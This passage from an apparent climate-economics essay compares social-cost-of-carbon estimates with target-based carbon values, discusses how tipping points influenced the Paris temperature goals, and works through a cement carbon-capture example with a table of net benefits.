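Joseph Aldy and colleagues reply in *Keep climate policy focused on the social cost of carbon* (2021) that a target hides the trade-off between costs and damage without removing it. Somebody still has to choose a target date of 2050 over 2040 or 2060, and a sensible choice depends on how much harm the extra emissions would do. In the British-style example, if Parliament raised the required cut to 75 million tonnes and the next option cost £500, the carbon value would jump to £500. Analysts would then approve measures at that price without asking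 whether the damage avoided was worth as much. EPA similarly accepts that the cost of meeting a target can help a government find the cheapest way to reach it, but rejects that cost as a measure of damage.

Aldy and colleagues are right that a target can reflect the risk of an AMOC collapse only if the people who chose it took that risk into account. But judgements can also be hidden in a damage estimate. The EPA's economists left out the rainfall changes that follow a collapse, which valued them at zero, and few people outside the field would notice. A vote in Parliament on a net-zero date is at least public. Using a target makes most sense when abatement costs are much better known than damage, as they are for the next ten years but much less so for 2050.

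### How far tipping points shaped the 1.5 and 2°C goals

If a target is supposed to cover the risk of tipping, it matters how governments chose it. Tipping points had a real but limited influence on the Paris goals.

The 2°C figure is older than most research on tipping points. Nordhaus observed in the 1970s that warming of 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. In 1990 a group convened by the Stockholm Environment Institute proposed limits of 1 and 2°C. It warned that ecosystems might respond rapidly and unpredictably above 1°C, so the risk of abrupt change was one of the early reasons for limiting warming. European ministers endorsed 2°C in 1996, and the world's governments followed at the climate conferences of 2009 and 2010.

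Small island states pressed for a 1.5°C limit on warming, mainly because rising seas threatened their survival. A United Nations review that ended in 2015 concluded that 2°C of warming was unsafe and that governments should treat it as an upper limit. The Paris Agreement adopted both figures later that year.

Nobody derived either number from an estimated threshold, and the thresholds then in use would have supported higher numbers. Stern recalls that in 2006 researchers expected tipping points such as the collapse of the Amazon forest at 3.5 or 4°C. The IPCC assessment current in 2015 rated the risk of large, irreversible changes as high once the world had warmed by about another 3°C, and as moderate well before that. The timeline in Global Tipping Points' *Planetary Solvency Dashboard* therefore goes too far in claiming that the assessment placed the severe risks above 5°C. The review that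 put several thresholds near 1.5°C was not published until 2022.

The temperature goals therefore reflect a general fear of abrupt change, along with concern about heat, crops, reefs and rising seas. Tipping thresholds are too uncertain to identify one temperature as the limit. A carbon value derived from these goals includes tipping points only to the extent that this general fear shaped the goals. Later evidence that some thresholds may be lower than previously thought has not changed them.

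### Planetary solvency and Stern's assessment in 2026

Actuaries assess how likely an insurance company is to be unable to pay its claims, and whether that chance is acceptably small. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, and the University of Exeter apply the same approach to the planet and call it "planetary solvency". In the Global Tipping Points dashboard, they rate the risks to climate, nature, society and the economy, both today and on the path to 2050. They assign each risk one of six likelihood bands, from under 1 per cent to at least 90 per cent, and one of five severity levels. They compare the result with a "risk appetite", the amount of risk society is prepared to accept.

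The actuaries rate the climate amber today and red on its current path, and the economy green today and amber on that path. Broad bands suit risks without agreed probabilities better than exact percentages do. But the actuaries still have to choose a band, and calling severe economic losses "possible" commits them to a chance of 40 to 60 per cent. For their economic rating, they also cite a forecast that climate change will cost 19 per cent of GDP by 2050, the figure from the *Nature* paper that Kotz and colleagues retracted in December 2025.

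Planetary solvency could help a government choose a target, because using it requires people to state how much risk of ruin they would accept. But it does not provide a carbon value per tonne, so an official could not use it to decide whether a cement plant should capture its emissions.

Stern reached a similar view in an October 2026 article, twenty years after the Stern Review. He thinks that warming of 2 to 2.5°C could set off major tipping points, which could then reinforce one another and force billions of people to move. He finds it "spurious" to express such an outcome as a percentage of GDP, but still concludes, as the Review did, that the benefits of strong and early action far outweigh the costs. The two claims are compatible if the loss is so large that any reasonable figure would exceed the cost of preventing it. That reasoning supports strong action in general, but it can't show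 which of two expensive measures to choose.

Stern's targets have become stricter as well. The Review discussed cutting world emissions by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2050, while Stern now supports net zero by 2050. His reason is that greenhouse gas concentrations stop rising only when removals match emissions. He is certain that warming will pass 1.5°C, but thinks the world can still hold it well below 2°C and might bring it back to 1.5°C in later decades.

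### One measure judged by both methods

Suppose a cement works could capture a million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 for $300 a tonne. To make the official values comparable, the table converts the EPA's figures to 2022 dollars and the British figure to dollars at the 2022 average exchange rate, about $1.24 to the pound. It does not adjust the figures from Kaufman and colleagues for inflation. Doing so would raise them slightly.

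| Carbon value for 2030 | Dollars per tonne | Net benefit of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, discount rate starting at 2.5% | $157 | −$143 million |
| EPA, starting at 2% | $257 | −$43 million |
| EPA, starting at 2%, with 24.5% added for tipping points | $320 | $20 million |
| EPA, starting at 1.5% | $425 | $125 million |
| UK central value | $365 | $65 million |
| Kaufman and colleagues, net zero by 2050 | $77 to $124 | −$223 million to −$176 million |
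| US guidance since May 2025 | No value | −$300 million |

The measure is justified at the British carbon value but not at the EPA's central value. It would pass at the EPA's value if tipping points added at least 17 per cent, and Dietz and colleagues estimate that they add 24.5 per cent. But that total includes the ice sheets and the AMOC, and the EPA's estimate already covers at least part of their main modelled effects. Permafrost, methane hydrates, the Amazon and the Indian monsoon together add about 23 per cent, which is still enough. Without hydrates, whose effect is probably too high in that model, the other three add only about 10 per cent, and the measure fails at the resulting value of $282 a tonne. Explicit modelling could therefore change the decision, but the result would depend on the hydrate estimate, which is one of the least reliable parts of the model.

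A British official would not need to settle any of this. The measure passes because Britain is expected to need cuts at least that expensive to meet its target. It would fail if cheaper ways of meeting the target brought the carbon value below $300, or if Parliament loosened the target, even if the risk of tipping had grown.

The two methods agree on every measure only if the target is set where the cost of avoiding the last tonne equals the damage that tonne would have done. The British value is about 42 per cent above the EPA's, so a measure that costs the full British value per tonne is worth its cost on the EPA's figures only if the damage they omit would raise the estimate by at least that much. Tipping points alone add less than that in the main version of Dietz and colleagues' model, and slightly more in Moore and colleagues' average from the literature. Cheaper measures don't depend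 on the omitted damage. One that costs $60 a tonne is worth its cost at every value in the table, and fails only where the government assigns no value to carbon.
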